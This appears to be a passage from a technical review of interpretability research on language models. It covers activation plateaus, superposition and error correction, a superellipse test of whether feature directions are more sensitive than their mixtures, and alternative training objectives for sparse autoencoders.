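Covariance can't explain this separation, although it explained nearly all of the average effect of random errors in Lee and Heimersheim's comparison. The two results are compatible because the barriers lie between activations, where only large errors reach them, and averaging over many errors can hide their effect.

The natural pairs came from random positions in random documents, so the test mostly covers activations that are far apart. Finlayson and colleagues expect a more complicated picture for the same token in slightly different contexts. That case is the relevant one for many SAE errors, which are much shorter than the distance between unrelated activations. The speed also describes intermediate activations, and a high barrier there need not mean a large change in the prediction, though their experiments on steering across basins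 suggest that it often does.

Natural activations usually get moderately longer at each layer, but many artificial ones shrink. A threshold on this growth separated natural activations from normally distributed ones with an AUROC of at least 0.965 at the best layer of each model in the table. When the researchers inserted artificial activations into a model, the growth rates of those activations gradually approached the natural rate over the following layers.

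Finlayson and colleagues interpret this drift as error correction. It is error correction in a weak sense, because an artificial activation has no original to return to. The growth rate is also a single number, so two activations can have the same rate but carry entirely different information. A model might turn a damaged activation into one that later layers can process normally and still give the wrong answer.

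### What a threshold does to the local prediction

Two neurons are enough to produce a plateau with a sharp edge. Suppose again that a model continues "The cat sat on the" with "mat" (probability 0.6), "floor" (0.3) or "sofa" (0.1), and that an error of length t along some direction raises the logit of "sofa" by

s(t) = 0.02t + [t − 10]₊ − [t − 14]₊,

where [z]₊ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The logit rises slowly up to a length of 10, about fifty times faster between 10 and 14, and slowly again after that. G at the original activation depends only on the initial slope of 0.02, so the predicted KL is ½ × 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.02t)².

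| Error length | Rise in logit | Predicted KL | Exact KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.00045 | 0.00046 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.0018 | 0.0019 |
| 12 | 2.24 | 0.0026 | 0.39 |
| 14 | 4.28 | 0.0035 | 1.67 |
| 20 | 4.40 | 0.0072 | 1.76 |

The prediction is nearly perfect up to the edge of the plateau, but at an error length of 12 it is about 150 times too low. Doubling the length from 10 to 20 multiplies the KL by more than 900 instead of the predicted four, and nearly all of that increase comes between 10 and 14.

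Measuring G at both ends doesn't improve the prediction. At a length of 20, G along this direction is almost the same as at zero, because both points lie on flat stretches. At 12, G is about 7,000 times larger, and a prediction made from there overestimates the effect instead. The formula gives a KL of 8.3 for moving from 12 to 20, but the true value is 0.49. Cavanagh and colleagues' prompt edits showed a milder version of this pattern, which is why integrating the metric along the whole path predicted the edits' effects much better than measuring it at the ends.

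The close agreement between predicted and measured KL in larger models is compatible with plateaus and thresholds. Picozzi chose steps small enough for the local formula to apply, so those 99 comparisons don't test what happens beyond a plateau's edge. Wang and colleagues also say their formula applies only to small steps, and they recompute the metric as they steer. For the 8B models, however, they reuse the Jacobian from the starting point to save computation. The recomputed metric then reflects changes in the softmax's sensitivity but would miss a steep stretch in the layers between the steered activation and the softmax.

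Thresholds also make average error length a poor predictor of the average effect across a dataset. Suppose 95 of 100 tokens have errors of length 9 and the other five have errors of length 14, all along the direction in the table. The average length is 9.25 and the average KL is about 0.085, nearly all of it from the five long errors. If all 100 errors had length 9.25, the average KL would be about 0.0016. An SAE with a slightly larger average error could therefore have a much lower average KL if fewer of its errors extend past the edge of a plateau.

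### Why a network would have plateaus

Heimersheim and Mendel looked for plateaus because a theory predicted them. Under superposition, a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the feature directions can't all be perpendicular, and each active feature also produces small readings along many others. In 768 dimensions, 20 active features of strength 1 with randomly chosen directions would give an inactive feature a typical reading of about 0.16 instead of 0. Hänni and colleagues argued in 2024 that a network computing with such features must suppress this interference, which would otherwise build up from layer to layer. A network could suppress it by ignoring readings below some threshold.

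Under this theory, a random error spreads thinly over many features, so it stays below each threshold until it is large. An artificial activation contains moderate amounts of many features, some of them already near a threshold, so even a small error has an effect. The theory predicted plateaus before anyone had measured them in GPT-2, which counts in its favour. A later check with an SAE fitted the theory less well. When Heimersheim fed random directions into the SAE, they activated between 10 and 20,000 latents, most often about 30, which isn't obviously a thin spread over many features. But Heimersheim doubted that the SAE's encoder was the right tool for this.

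Lawrence Chan, who had developed the theory with Hänni, Mendel and Dmitry Vaintrob, replied that the report's results can be explained without superposition. A well-trained model predicts normal text correctly, and the correct prediction rarely depends on small variations in the input. For example, if a model is given the same exam question after different sets of worked examples, its activations will differ slightly but its answer should not. Training therefore favours models whose output changes little near real activations, but it creates no such pressure near artificial ones. Chan added that moving an activation in a random direction barely changes its component along any particular feature direction, because most directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to each other.

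Heimersheim agreed that the experiment can't tell whether a model uses superposition, but answered that Chan's account gives a reason to expect insensitivity without explaining how the network achieves it. The layers still have to shrink the error somehow, and the test at the twelfth layer suggested that the conversion to probabilities wasn't shrinking it. Heimersheim concluded that the results require some kind of error correction, though not necessarily the kind the theory describes.

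Chan's account and the later work on MLPs both seem right, because Chan explains why training would favour plateaus and the later work describes part of how the network produces them. Neither shows whether the noise that the MLPs remove is interference. The growth of plateaus during training doesn't show this either, since a network would have to learn to suppress interference just as it would have to learn any other kind of robustness.

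Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim favour error correction, and also suggest that natural activations may lie near a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the full space, and that later layers may move stray activations back toward it. Artificial activations drift toward natural growth rates, which fits this idea well. The barriers are harder to explain this way, because a pull toward one connected surface wouldn't by itself push natural activations apart. The surface would need to contain separate basins, or the barriers would have to lie where the circle between two activations leaves the surface.

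Moving activations along the surface would help to distinguish these possibilities. If the layers only correct departures from the surface, the output should change steadily along a path through the activations of gradually changing texts, but jump along a straight line between the same endpoints. If the layers correct interference, both paths should show thresholds wherever a feature switches on. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's main test instead compares single feature directions with mixtures of them.

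Small networks with known features offer a more direct test of Chan's objection. A network with at least as many dimensions as features can give each feature its own perpendicular direction, so there is no interference to suppress. If such a network still developed plateaus when trained on noisy inputs, ordinary robustness would be enough to explain them. If plateaus appeared only when there were more features than dimensions, that would be strong evidence for the theory.

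## Whether feature directions are especially sensitive

Some directions are far more sensitive than others, but a sensitive direction isn't necessarily a feature. Even the most sensitive direction at a layer could be a blend of many features with no meaning of its own. If sensitivity did single out features, researchers could look for them by measuring a model's responses, without labelled texts or an SAE trained on a particular dataset. In June 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim published a test for one sign of such a link, a stronger response to single feature directions than to mixtures of them.

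### Why computing in superposition would favour features

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes how a network could compute with more features than it has dimensions. In the paper's model, each feature is either 0 or 1, only a few are 1 at once, and an activation is the sum of the active features' directions. One layer can then compute the logical AND of many pairs of features. Errors from interference can grow over many layers, potentially exponentially, so the network alternates computing layers with correction layers, which take roughly d^1.5 features stored in d dimensions and return them with less interference. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) uses a different construction to remove the error, which also works at any depth.

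A correction layer has to push readings near 0 back to 0 and leave readings near 1 alone. Suppose it does this with a threshold of 0.5 for each feature. An error of length 0.6 along one feature's direction crosses the threshold. An error of the same length split evenly between two perpendicular feature directions adds only 0.42 to each, so the layer removes it. The split error would need a length of 0.71 to cross the threshold. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call this pattern feature-specific error correction.

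These constructions prove that a network could work this way, but they don't show that language models do. They also assume sparse features that take only two values, and their guarantees hold only for sufficiently large networks.

### What a quadratic form can't do

The matrix G can't produce this pattern. Let u and v be perpendicular directions of length one. Their even mixtures are (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2, with sensitivities

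½(uᵀGu + vᵀGv) ± uᵀGv.

The two mixtures have the same average sensitivity as u and v, so at least one mixture must be at least as sensitive as the less sensitive of u and v, whatever G is.

Having more features than dimensions makes this worse, because G has at most d nonzero eigenvalues and so can't make more than d independent directions more sensitive than the rest. If the features are spread evenly over the space, their average sensitivity is tr(G)/d, the same as for isotropic random directions. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) found such an even spread in a small network that stored 20 features in 10 dimensions, as ten pairs of opposite directions.

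They also show how a matrix can favour a limited number of features. They added an attention head that had to respond to one pair of features. During training, the directions of those two features became perpendicular to all the others and lined up with the head's leading singular vectors, the directions its weight matrix amplifies most. In a larger network with 100 features in 50 dimensions, 40 features lined up with singular vectors. Singular vectors are perpendicular to one another, so features that line up with different ones must be nearly perpendicular too, and a 50-dimensional space can hold at most 50 mutually perpendicular directions.

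G changes from prompt to prompt, so a model could be especially sensitive to different features in different contexts, and to more than d features in total. The result for two directions and their mixtures still holds within each context. The response to a small enough error is approximately quadratic, so feature-specific error correction can appear only when errors are too large for the local formula.

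### Rotating toward a mixture

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim take two candidate directions, make them perpendicular to the activation and to each other, and call the results u and v. They rotate the activation toward u, toward v, and toward a range of mixtures cos φ · u + sin φ · v. For each mixture they record the plateau-breaking angle α(φ). The threshold for a pair is half the largest response along u or along v, whichever is smaller, so both directions are certain to cross it. They then choose the exponent p that best fits

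(sin α(φ) cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α(φ) sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1,

where α₁ and α₂ are the plateau-breaking angles for u and v alone. The formula uses sines because rotating an activation x by α moves it sideways by ‖x‖ sin α. It describes a superellipse, which is an ordinary ellipse at p = 2 and bulges toward a rectangle as p grows.

Directions can differ greatly in sensitivity even when the exponent is 2, because the formula divides by each direction's own plateau-breaking angle. The table gives the angle at which an even mixture breaks the plateau in two invented cases.

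| Exponent p | u breaks at 11.5°, v at 23.6° | Both break at 20° |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.7° | 20.0° |
| 2.4 | 15.3° | 21.2° |
| 3 | 15.8° | 22.6° |
| No limit (p → ∞) | 16.4° | 28.9° |

When u and v are equally sensitive, an even mixture has to go 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as far as either one alone to have the same effect, measured by the sine of the angle. This is 1.06 times as far at p = 2.4, 1.12 times at p = 3, and never more than 1.41 times. If their sensitivities differ, the mixture can still be more sensitive than the weaker direction, as in the middle column. An exponent above 2 therefore means that mixtures are less sensitive than they would be with a quadratic response, but not always less sensitive than both of their parts.

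### The measured exponents

The main experiment used Gemma-2-9B, with 30 short pieces of web text as starting points. The contrastive directions covered 14 contrasts such as gender, wealth and honesty, along with 10 natural languages and 9 programming languages. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used only the 318 of 528 possible pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.1, because making two overlapping directions perpendicular changes what they represent. For wealth and gender, p was 2.40. Steering with a mixture of the two also produced a sensible continuation, about a homeless woman with no money.

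They ran the same test on the SAE latents most active on web text, and on directions from MELBO, a method that optimises a direction for its effect on later layers. Three kinds of direction served as controls. The last column below converts each mean exponent into the extra distance an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions would need.

| Kind of direction | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p | Extra distance |
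|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 | 6.2% |
| SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 | 3.3% |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 | 0.5% |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 | 0.5% |

The contrastive directions are clearly different from the controls. The evidence for MELBO is weaker because its interval nearly reaches 2 and overlaps those of all three controls. The principal components, the directions in which activations vary most, show no preference, so high variance alone doesn't explain the result.

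Random differences are the most informative control because they differ from contrastive directions only in lacking a concept. In 2024, Heimersheim and Mendel treated the difference between two real activations as a feature direction. The new result suggests that averages of such differences aren't special, which fits Lee and Heimersheim's correction. A single difference could still have a higher exponent, because averaging 30 of them dilutes the features in each one.

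Feature directions are slightly more sensitive than mixtures of them. Even for contrastive directions, an even mixture needs only about 6% more distance, whereas the study's directions differed up to 70-fold in sensitivity as measured by KL. The difference between feature directions and mixtures therefore explains very little of why two errors of equal length have different effects.

### Checks and other explanations

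If contrastive directions are close to real features, turning them away from those features should weaken the effect. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim turned each direction in 40 contrastive pairs gradually toward a random one and repeated the test. The median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to about 2.0. This shows that the contrastive directions are better than their random neighbours, but not that they are the best directions nearby. Turning them toward the true feature, if there is one, might raise the exponent.

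The contrastive result also held in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. It held under changes to the layers, threshold, text source and response measure, and when the researchers added the directions instead of rotating toward them. The mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across all these variations. The result for SAE latents is less secure because they were tested only in Gemma-2-9B.

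An exponent above 2 rules out a quadratic response, but it doesn't show that the model has more features than dimensions. A network without superposition would also have an exponent above 2 if it had one threshold for each of d perpendicular directions. Gemma-2-9B's residual stream has 3,584 dimensions, and the test covered 33 contrastive directions. To use the counting argument as evidence for superposition, researchers would need to find more than 3,584 distinct directions that each produce a stronger response than their mixtures do.

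Later layers might also be moving stray activations back toward a surface of natural ones, rather than correcting interference. In that case, a push toward French or toward Python might follow the surface, while a push halfway between them would lead to a region where real texts rarely produce activations. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim accept that such a surface is broadly consistent with their observations. They argue that under either explanation the model treats the candidate directions differently from the controls, and the data support that narrower claim.

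### A network with known features

Nobody can check whether a candidate direction in a language model is a true feature, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim repeated the test on a two-layer network whose features are known, because each input coordinate is one feature. The network removes noise from its input and has 4, 8 or 16 times as many features as neurons. Its weights are random, apart from two scaling factors that the researchers tuned. The exponent was between 3 and 3.4 for true feature directions, and it fell toward 2 as they turned the directions away from the features.

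In the toy network, the exponent dropped to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the tested directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the true features. Contrastive directions in language models have similar exponents, so the true features of a language model could have exponents well above 2.4 if contrastive directions only approximate them. This is only a possibility, because the toy network differs from a transformer in its depth, activation function and use of two-valued features.

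In one example from the network, with 8,192 features, errors along single features crossed the threshold at a length of 4.1 to 4.3. Errors along an even mixture of two features crossed it at 4.70, and errors in isotropic random directions at 5.93. The error had to be about 12% longer along the mixture than along a single feature, as expected for p = 3.

The formula fits random directions less well. A random direction is a mixture of all 8,192 features, and with p = 3 the formula predicts that it would have to go nearly four times as far as a single feature. It went only 1.4 times as far. An exponent fitted to pairs therefore can't be extended to errors spread over thousands of features, which may include interference and many SAE errors.

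### Sensitive directions and favoured directions

Results for SAE latents show why the two ideas need separate measurements. In an experiment before the exponent test, researchers rotated activations in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B toward contrastive directions for language, programming language and gender. They compared these directions with the SAE latents most active on each text and with differences between random activations. The contrastive directions broke the plateau at much smaller angles. The SAE latents mostly behaved like the random differences, and the researchers found the same result when they chose latents at random or measured KL.

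This is compatible with the exponent of 2.28 for SAE latents, because the exponent depends only on how a direction's sensitivity compares with that of its mixtures. SAE latents could be no more sensitive than random differences and still be more sensitive than mixtures of one another. The two studies may also have tested different parts of the dictionary, since the earlier one chose latents mostly by their activity on a single text and the later one by their activity on a large sample.

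The earlier comparison was also somewhat uneven. The researchers applied the English-to-Mandarin contrastive vector to English texts, where it adds what Mandarin texts have in common and subtracts what English texts have in common, whereas an SAE latent only adds something. Some of the contrastive directions' advantage may therefore come from removing part of the original activation, the same problem Lee and Heimersheim found in the 2024 experiment. The exponent test is less vulnerable to this problem because it starts from unrelated web text and compares the directions only with their own mixtures.

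Directions from the Jacobian lens produced the opposite combination. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* found that swapping these directions often changed a model's answer as intended. But when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested them at layer 36 of the 64-layer Qwen3.6-27B, the model didn't favour them over their mixtures, though it did favour contrastive directions. They used 100 pairs of directions for Chinese words because the directions for English words overlapped too much. Ferreira da Silva wrote that the result lowered their trust in the lens, but also in their own test, since the lens otherwise seems to work well.

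The conflict may be smaller than it looks. The lens is linear, so a mixture of the directions for two words is the direction that raises a mixture of their logits, and the calculation doesn't favour single words over mixtures. The lens could therefore find directions that affect a model's output without finding the units in which the model computes. For example, *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) describes other directions as combinations of a few lens directions. Such a description can be accurate about how a direction affects the output even if the model doesn't process the parts separately.

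### Searching for features directly

If features have high exponents, searching for directions that maximise the exponent might find them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried this and found directions with high exponents that didn't otherwise behave like features. They conclude, from what they call preliminary results, that an exponent above 2 is probably necessary for a feature but not sufficient.

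*In search of natural features*, a later forum report on GPT-2 small, describes a related search that had similar problems. It scores a direction by how much more an MLP layer amplifies changes along it when the activation's component in that direction is already large. In a linear layer, every direction would score zero. SAE latents scored higher on average than ordinary activations, which supports the idea that the model treats them specially, but they weren't even approximate maxima of the score. The search started from the activations of more than 100,000 tokens and always ended at one of the same four directions, which were associated with the word "the", white space, the middles of words and abstract nouns.

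The researcher currently guesses that such directions mostly don't behave like features in the usual sense, though the noun direction may be an exception. The number of maxima depends on the details of the score, and an earlier version of the score produced around 100. Some of the structure may reflect the directions in which activations vary most, since three principal components account for 84% of the squared length of the directions found.

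The same report includes a rough version of the mixture test on GPT-2 XL, using pairs of directions with extreme scores. The plateau's boundary was far from an ellipse and curved inward in places. A superellipse with an exponent above 2 never curves inward, so this result departs from a quadratic response in a different way and doesn't confirm the earlier one.

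## Training and judging reconstructions by their effect

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can't represent everything in an activation using a few dozen latents, so its training objective determines what it leaves out. Squared error favours large components, whether or not later layers use them. Suppose activations have two independent components with variances of 100 and 1, and the SAE can represent only one. Leaving out the large component adds 100 to the average squared error, while leaving out the small one adds only 1, so training keeps the large one. But if G is diagonal with values 0.001 and 1, leaving out the large component adds ½ × 0.001 × 100 = 0.05 nats of predicted KL, while leaving out the small one adds ½ × 1 × 1 = 0.5 nats. The SAE trained on squared error therefore has ten times the predicted KL of one that keeps the small component.

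A late layer of GPT-2 small has a direction much like the large component. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) replaced the activation's component along this direction with the component from another text, at every token after the first. The resulting KL divergence was only 0.01, the lowest for any of the 30 leading principal components. An ordinary SAE used 593 latents for this direction, while an SAE that they trained on how its reconstructions affected the output used only 2.

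### Objectives that take the effect into account

The table lists the main alternatives to squared error. Each also needs a sparsity penalty or a fixed number of active latents. In the fourth row, xₖ is the original activation at a later layer k, and x̂ₖ is the activation there after the replacement.

| Objective | Error term | What training needs |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | ‖δ‖² | Stored activations |
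| Fisher-weighted error | ½δᵀGδ | Derivatives of the later layers at the original activation |
| Output KL | KL(P‖Q) | A run of the later layers on each reconstruction, and a backward pass through them |
| Output KL plus later activations | KL(P‖Q) + β × average of ‖x̂ₖ − xₖ‖² over later layers | The same, plus the original activations at the later layers |
| Gradient-based choice of latents | ‖δ‖² | The gradient of the model's loss at each activation, to choose the active latents |

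Fisher-weighted error is the most direct replacement for squared error, but none of the studies below uses it. It needn't take much compute. Because G = Σ P(y) g_y g_yᵀ, the error δᵀGδ is the average of (g_y · δ)² over tokens y drawn from the model's own prediction. A researcher could draw one token at each position, compute the gradients for a whole text in a single backward pass, and store them with the activations. The SAE could then train on (g · δ)² without running the language model again. These gradients would also include effects on later predictions.

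The main weakness of this objective is that an error in an insensitive direction adds almost nothing to the loss, so the error could grow until it crossed the edge of an activation plateau. Adding a squared-error term to the loss would keep such errors small. Output KL doesn't have this weakness, because it measures the effect of the actual reconstruction.

Jacobian SAEs sound similar, but their purpose is to make an MLP's computation sparse. They place one SAE at the MLP's input and another at its output, and penalise the Jacobian between the two sets of latents so that each output latent depends on few input latents. This penalty doesn't give harmful errors more weight.

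### End-to-end SAEs

Braun and colleagues use the name "end-to-end SAEs" for SAEs trained on output KL. They keep the language model's weights fixed while training the SAE. They train a second version that also has to match the activations at later layers. Neither version is penalised for error at the layer where the SAE is inserted.

Braun and colleagues used GPT-2 small, dictionaries of about 46,000 latents and about 410 million tokens of web text for their main tests. The table compares three SAEs that they chose from the middle of the model because all three raise the loss by similar amounts.

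| Trained on | L0 | Latents in use | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output KL | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output KL plus later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The ordinary SAE needs roughly twice as many active latents as the end-to-end versions to get a similar result. At equal L0, for values from 50 to 300, both end-to-end versions increase the loss by less than 45% of the ordinary SAE's increase. They also take 2 to 3.5 times as long to train. That extra computation would not have helped the ordinary SAE much, since neither doubling its training text nor enlarging its dictionary by two thirds made a noticeable difference.

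Some of the savings seem to come from dropping fine distinctions. The ordinary SAE has separate latents for the word "by" in phrases such as "led by", "killed by" and "stop by". In the SAE trained to match later activations as well, the corresponding latents respond to "by" or "from" in a broad range of contexts. Distinguishing the phrases helps reconstruct the activation but may matter little for predicting the next token.

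The latents of this version are no harder to interpret than those of ordinary SAEs. To measure this, Braun and colleagues had one language model describe each latent from the texts that activate it most, and another use the description to predict its activations. At similar L0, the scores didn't differ. At a similar rise in loss, the end-to-end latents scored higher at two of the three layers tested.

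### Matching the output with unusual activations

A reconstruction can give a low KL divergence without resembling the original activation. In the middle of GPT-2 small, reconstructions from the ordinary SAE in the table have on average 92% of the original length, compared with 56% for the SAE that also matches later activations and 31% for the one trained only on output KL. The later layers can still work with such short vectors because each begins by rescaling its input. This only partly compensates, since each layer adds its own output to a residual stream that is now too short. The shorter reconstructions also point in less accurate directions than those of the ordinary SAE.

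These short reconstructions may explain Lee and Heimersheim's finding that errors of end-to-end SAEs did little harm up to a length of about 50 and then became sharply harmful. Two activations at this layer are about 82 apart on average, which implies that a typical activation is at least about 58 long. An error of about that length that mostly shortens the activation would therefore bring it close to zero, and a longer one would reverse its direction. Normalisation can compensate for a shorter vector but not for a reversed one. If this explanation is right, the steep rise in harm has little to do with features crossing thresholds, but errors only slightly longer than those of these reconstructions would still do great damage.

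Lee and Heimersheim also added the directions of single latents to activations, using latents that weren't active in the text. Latents of the SAE trained only on output KL had the smallest effect of the three types, although the researchers had expected end-to-end latents to have the largest because training selects them for their effect. Latents of the version that also matches later activations had less effect than ordinary ones over short distances, but the gap shrank over longer distances. The researchers suggest that pure end-to-end latents spread more evenly over all directions, including insensitive ones. They note that comparing SAEs at the same L0, about 30 here, may be unfair because end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance at a given L0.

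Similar outputs can therefore come from different internal activations. Braun and colleagues found that the pure end-to-end SAE left the activations at every later layer much further from the originals than the ordinary SAE did, even though the two raised the loss by similar amounts. Retraining the pure end-to-end SAE from a different random seed also produced quite different latents, while the other two types learned similar latents each time. If many different dictionaries give nearly the same output, we can't tell from the output alone which one describes the original model's computation.

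Adding a loss term for matching later activations greatly reduces both problems. With this term, activations in the last layers were about as close to the originals as with an ordinary SAE. However, the term is again a squared Euclidean distance, so it also rewards the SAE for preserving large components that don't affect the layers after the matched ones. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that it may favour less important features.

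### A short fine-tuning step

Most of the benefit of end-to-end training doesn't require training end to end from the start. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trains an SAE on squared error and switches to a combined objective for the last 25 million tokens:

½(‖δ‖² + α · KL), with α = ‖δ‖² / KL.

The method recomputes α for every batch, so the two terms always have the same size. Otherwise, they could differ by a factor of 50 to 1,000, depending on the model and layer. Matching them also lets researchers keep the sparsity penalty from ordinary training.

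The fine-tuning step removed 20% to 50% of the rise in loss. In Gemma-2-2B, it took about half as long as combining KL and squared error throughout training, and did as well or better when 40 or more latents were active. With only 20 active, it did worse, and the loss was still falling when training stopped. Using KL alone in the fine-tuning step gave the same loss on new text but much larger squared errors, so including squared error did not make the output worse.

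The savings can be much larger than half. To train six SAEs at the middle layer of a model, researchers normally run the first half of the model once and use the stored activations for all six. End-to-end training multiplies the computation by four because it needs forward and backward passes, by two because it can't stop halfway through the model, and by six because it repeats the work for each SAE. Karvonen estimates that collecting activations could therefore take up to 48 times as much computation. End-to-end training also prevents researchers from shuffling activations from different texts, and shuffling usually improves training.

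A small linear correction to the reconstruction achieved about 60% of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and adding rank-2 matrices to the SAE's weights achieved more than half. Adding a correction after fine-tuning gave almost no further improvement. Karvonen concludes that SAEs trained on squared error share a simple fault that several methods can fix.

Sensitivities that differ between directions but not between tokens can't explain this fault on their own. For given latents, the decoder with the lowest average δᵀδ leaves errors that are uncorrelated with the latents, so no linear change to its output can lower the average of δᵀGδ for any fixed G. The benefit of the linear correction must come from something else, such as sensitivities that vary between tokens, errors that combine across tokens, or a decoder that had not fully converged. A fixed G can still improve an SAE, but only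 by changing which latents it learns and activates.

Lower loss didn't consistently produce more useful latents. Fine-tuned ReLU SAEs did better at detecting a concept with a single latent, and at changing one attribute of an entity (such as a city's country) while keeping the others. They did worse at removing a misleading cue from a classifier. The changes were smaller and less consistent for TopK SAEs. SAEs trained on KL and squared error throughout scored clearly lower on several of these tests, despite a similar rise in loss. Karvonen suspects the unshuffled training data, but all the SAEs in that comparison saw the same text in the same order. It's also possible that these SAEs describe the model's computation more accurately but score lower because the tests favour latents that match human concepts. The available tests can't distinguish these explanations.

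### Choosing latents by their gradient

Olmo and colleagues keep squared error as the loss and change how the SAE picks its active latents. Where a TopK SAE ranks latents by their activations zᵢ, a gradient SAE keeps the k latents with the largest values of

zᵢ(1 + β|wᵢ · g|),

where wᵢ is the latent's direction, g is the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the activation, and β is 100,000. The product zᵢ(wᵢ · g) estimates how much the loss would change if latent i were switched off. Training updates only the chosen latents, so the dictionary gradually shifts toward directions that affect the loss.

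In the middle of GPT-2 small, gradient SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as TopK SAEs and raised the loss slightly less. With 32 active latents, the gradient SAE left 34% of its dictionary unused, compared with 43% for TopK and 29% for an end-to-end SAE. Adding a gradient SAE latent's direction to activations raised the probability of the tokens associated with that latent, on average, more than five times as much as doing the same with a TopK latent, mostly because fewer gradient SAE latents had no effect.

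The method has to compute the gradient whenever the SAE is in use, not only during training. The gradient also depends on the next token in the text, which the model hasn't seen yet. The choice of latents could therefore carry information about that token into the reconstruction and make the rise in loss look smaller than it should. Computing the gradient with a token sampled from the model's own prediction would avoid this.

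### Preserving information for new probes

Decoder-preserving SAEs aim to keep information that a newly trained linear probe could recover. In their name, "decoder" refers to these probes and not to the part of the SAE that rebuilds the activation. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, stacks n activations as the rows of a matrix X and considers ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty λ on large weights. Whatever property y the probe is meant to predict, its predictions are K_X y, where

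K_X = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ.

The training loss is the ordinary squared error plus the squared difference between K_X and the same matrix for the reconstructions. Rotating all the reconstructions together leaves their matrix unchanged, because a new probe can adapt to the rotation. The later layers of the model can't adapt to it, so the loss still needs the ordinary squared error.

The added term reduces the advantage of large components but doesn't remove it. Suppose a reconstruction can keep only a limited number of directions, and let σ² be the sum of the activations' squared components along a direction. Leaving this direction out adds σ² to the squared error, but only (σ²/(σ² + nλ))² to the new term. If nλ = 1, omitting a direction with σ² = 100 adds 0.98 to the new term, and omitting one with σ² = 1 adds 0.25. Omitting the larger one still adds more, so without the extra constraints of a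 sparse code, minimizing either term would keep the same directions. Weighting some probing tasks more heavily can change which omissions add more.

In three pairs of SAEs for GPT-2 small, the method reduced the difference between the probes' predictions by 10.6% to 11.4%. The squared error stayed the same or fell slightly, and each SAE training step took 21% longer. But the objective doesn't involve the later layers, so it can preserve information that the model never uses, such as the date that Fadnavis and colleagues removed with little effect on the answers.

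Picozzi also describes a geometric correction for training SAEs, but it doesn't use G or any other measure of the effect on the output. It multiplies updates to the SAE's decoder by the inverse of E[hhᵀ], the average products of the latents' activations. This gives larger steps to latents that are rarely or weakly active, but the loss is still squared error. In a test with known directions planted in the activations of Pythia-410M, the correction raised the average absolute cosine similarity between learned and planted directions from 0.167 to 0.480 across three random seeds. This suggests that a better optimiser can find features that an ordinary one misses, but it isn't evidence about losses based on the output.

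### Equal errors with unequal consequences

Deshpande proves that squared error and sparsity together don't determine what a reconstruction preserves. The proof uses only two tokens, with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). Reconstruction A changes only the first activation, to (1.5, 0), and reconstruction B changes only the second, to (0, 1.5). Both have a total squared error of 0.25 and use one active latent per token.

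Suppose someone trains a ridge probe, with nλ = 1, to detect a property that only the first token has. For that token, the probe's output is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 with the original activations or with B, but 2.25/(2.25 + 1) ≈ 0.69 with A. For a property that only the second token has, A leaves the output unchanged and B distorts it. Neither reconstruction is therefore better for every probe. Deshpande shows that such pairs of reconstructions exist for every λ above zero.

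The proposition concerns new probes trained on each reconstruction, but the same two reconstructions can affect a model with fixed weights by different amounts. If G is diagonal with diagonal entries 4 and 0.04 at both tokens, the total predicted KL is 0.5 nats for A and 0.005 nats for B.

### Scores based on the loss

Measuring the rise in loss takes the later layers into account, but the loss recovered score makes the rise look small by comparing it with the increase caused by zeroing the activations. The score is also hard to compare between models. A stronger model has a lower original loss, so zeroing tends to raise its loss by more, and the same score allows a larger rise. Yet a given rise is more serious in a stronger model, because reducing the loss further takes more and more training. Converting the rise into lost training computation, as Gao and colleagues did, would account for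 this, but it requires a reliable curve of loss against computation, which researchers rarely have for the model they study.

The loss recovered can exceed 100%. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) chooses a layer for each token, based on how much the activation there contributes to the probability of the next token, and inserts the reconstruction only at that layer. In Llama-3.2-1B, with 64 active latents, the loss was 0.20 lower than that of the unmodified model, and the loss recovered was 103%. An ordinary TopK SAE raised the loss by 0.10.

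Zeng and colleagues attribute the improvement to the SAE removing parts of the activation that are unrelated to the prediction. Their method chooses the layer using the token that actually comes next, which may also contribute to the improvement. In either case, the reconstruction changed the model's predictions, so a lower loss isn't evidence of a more faithful copy. KL divergence from the original predictions would count these changes as errors.

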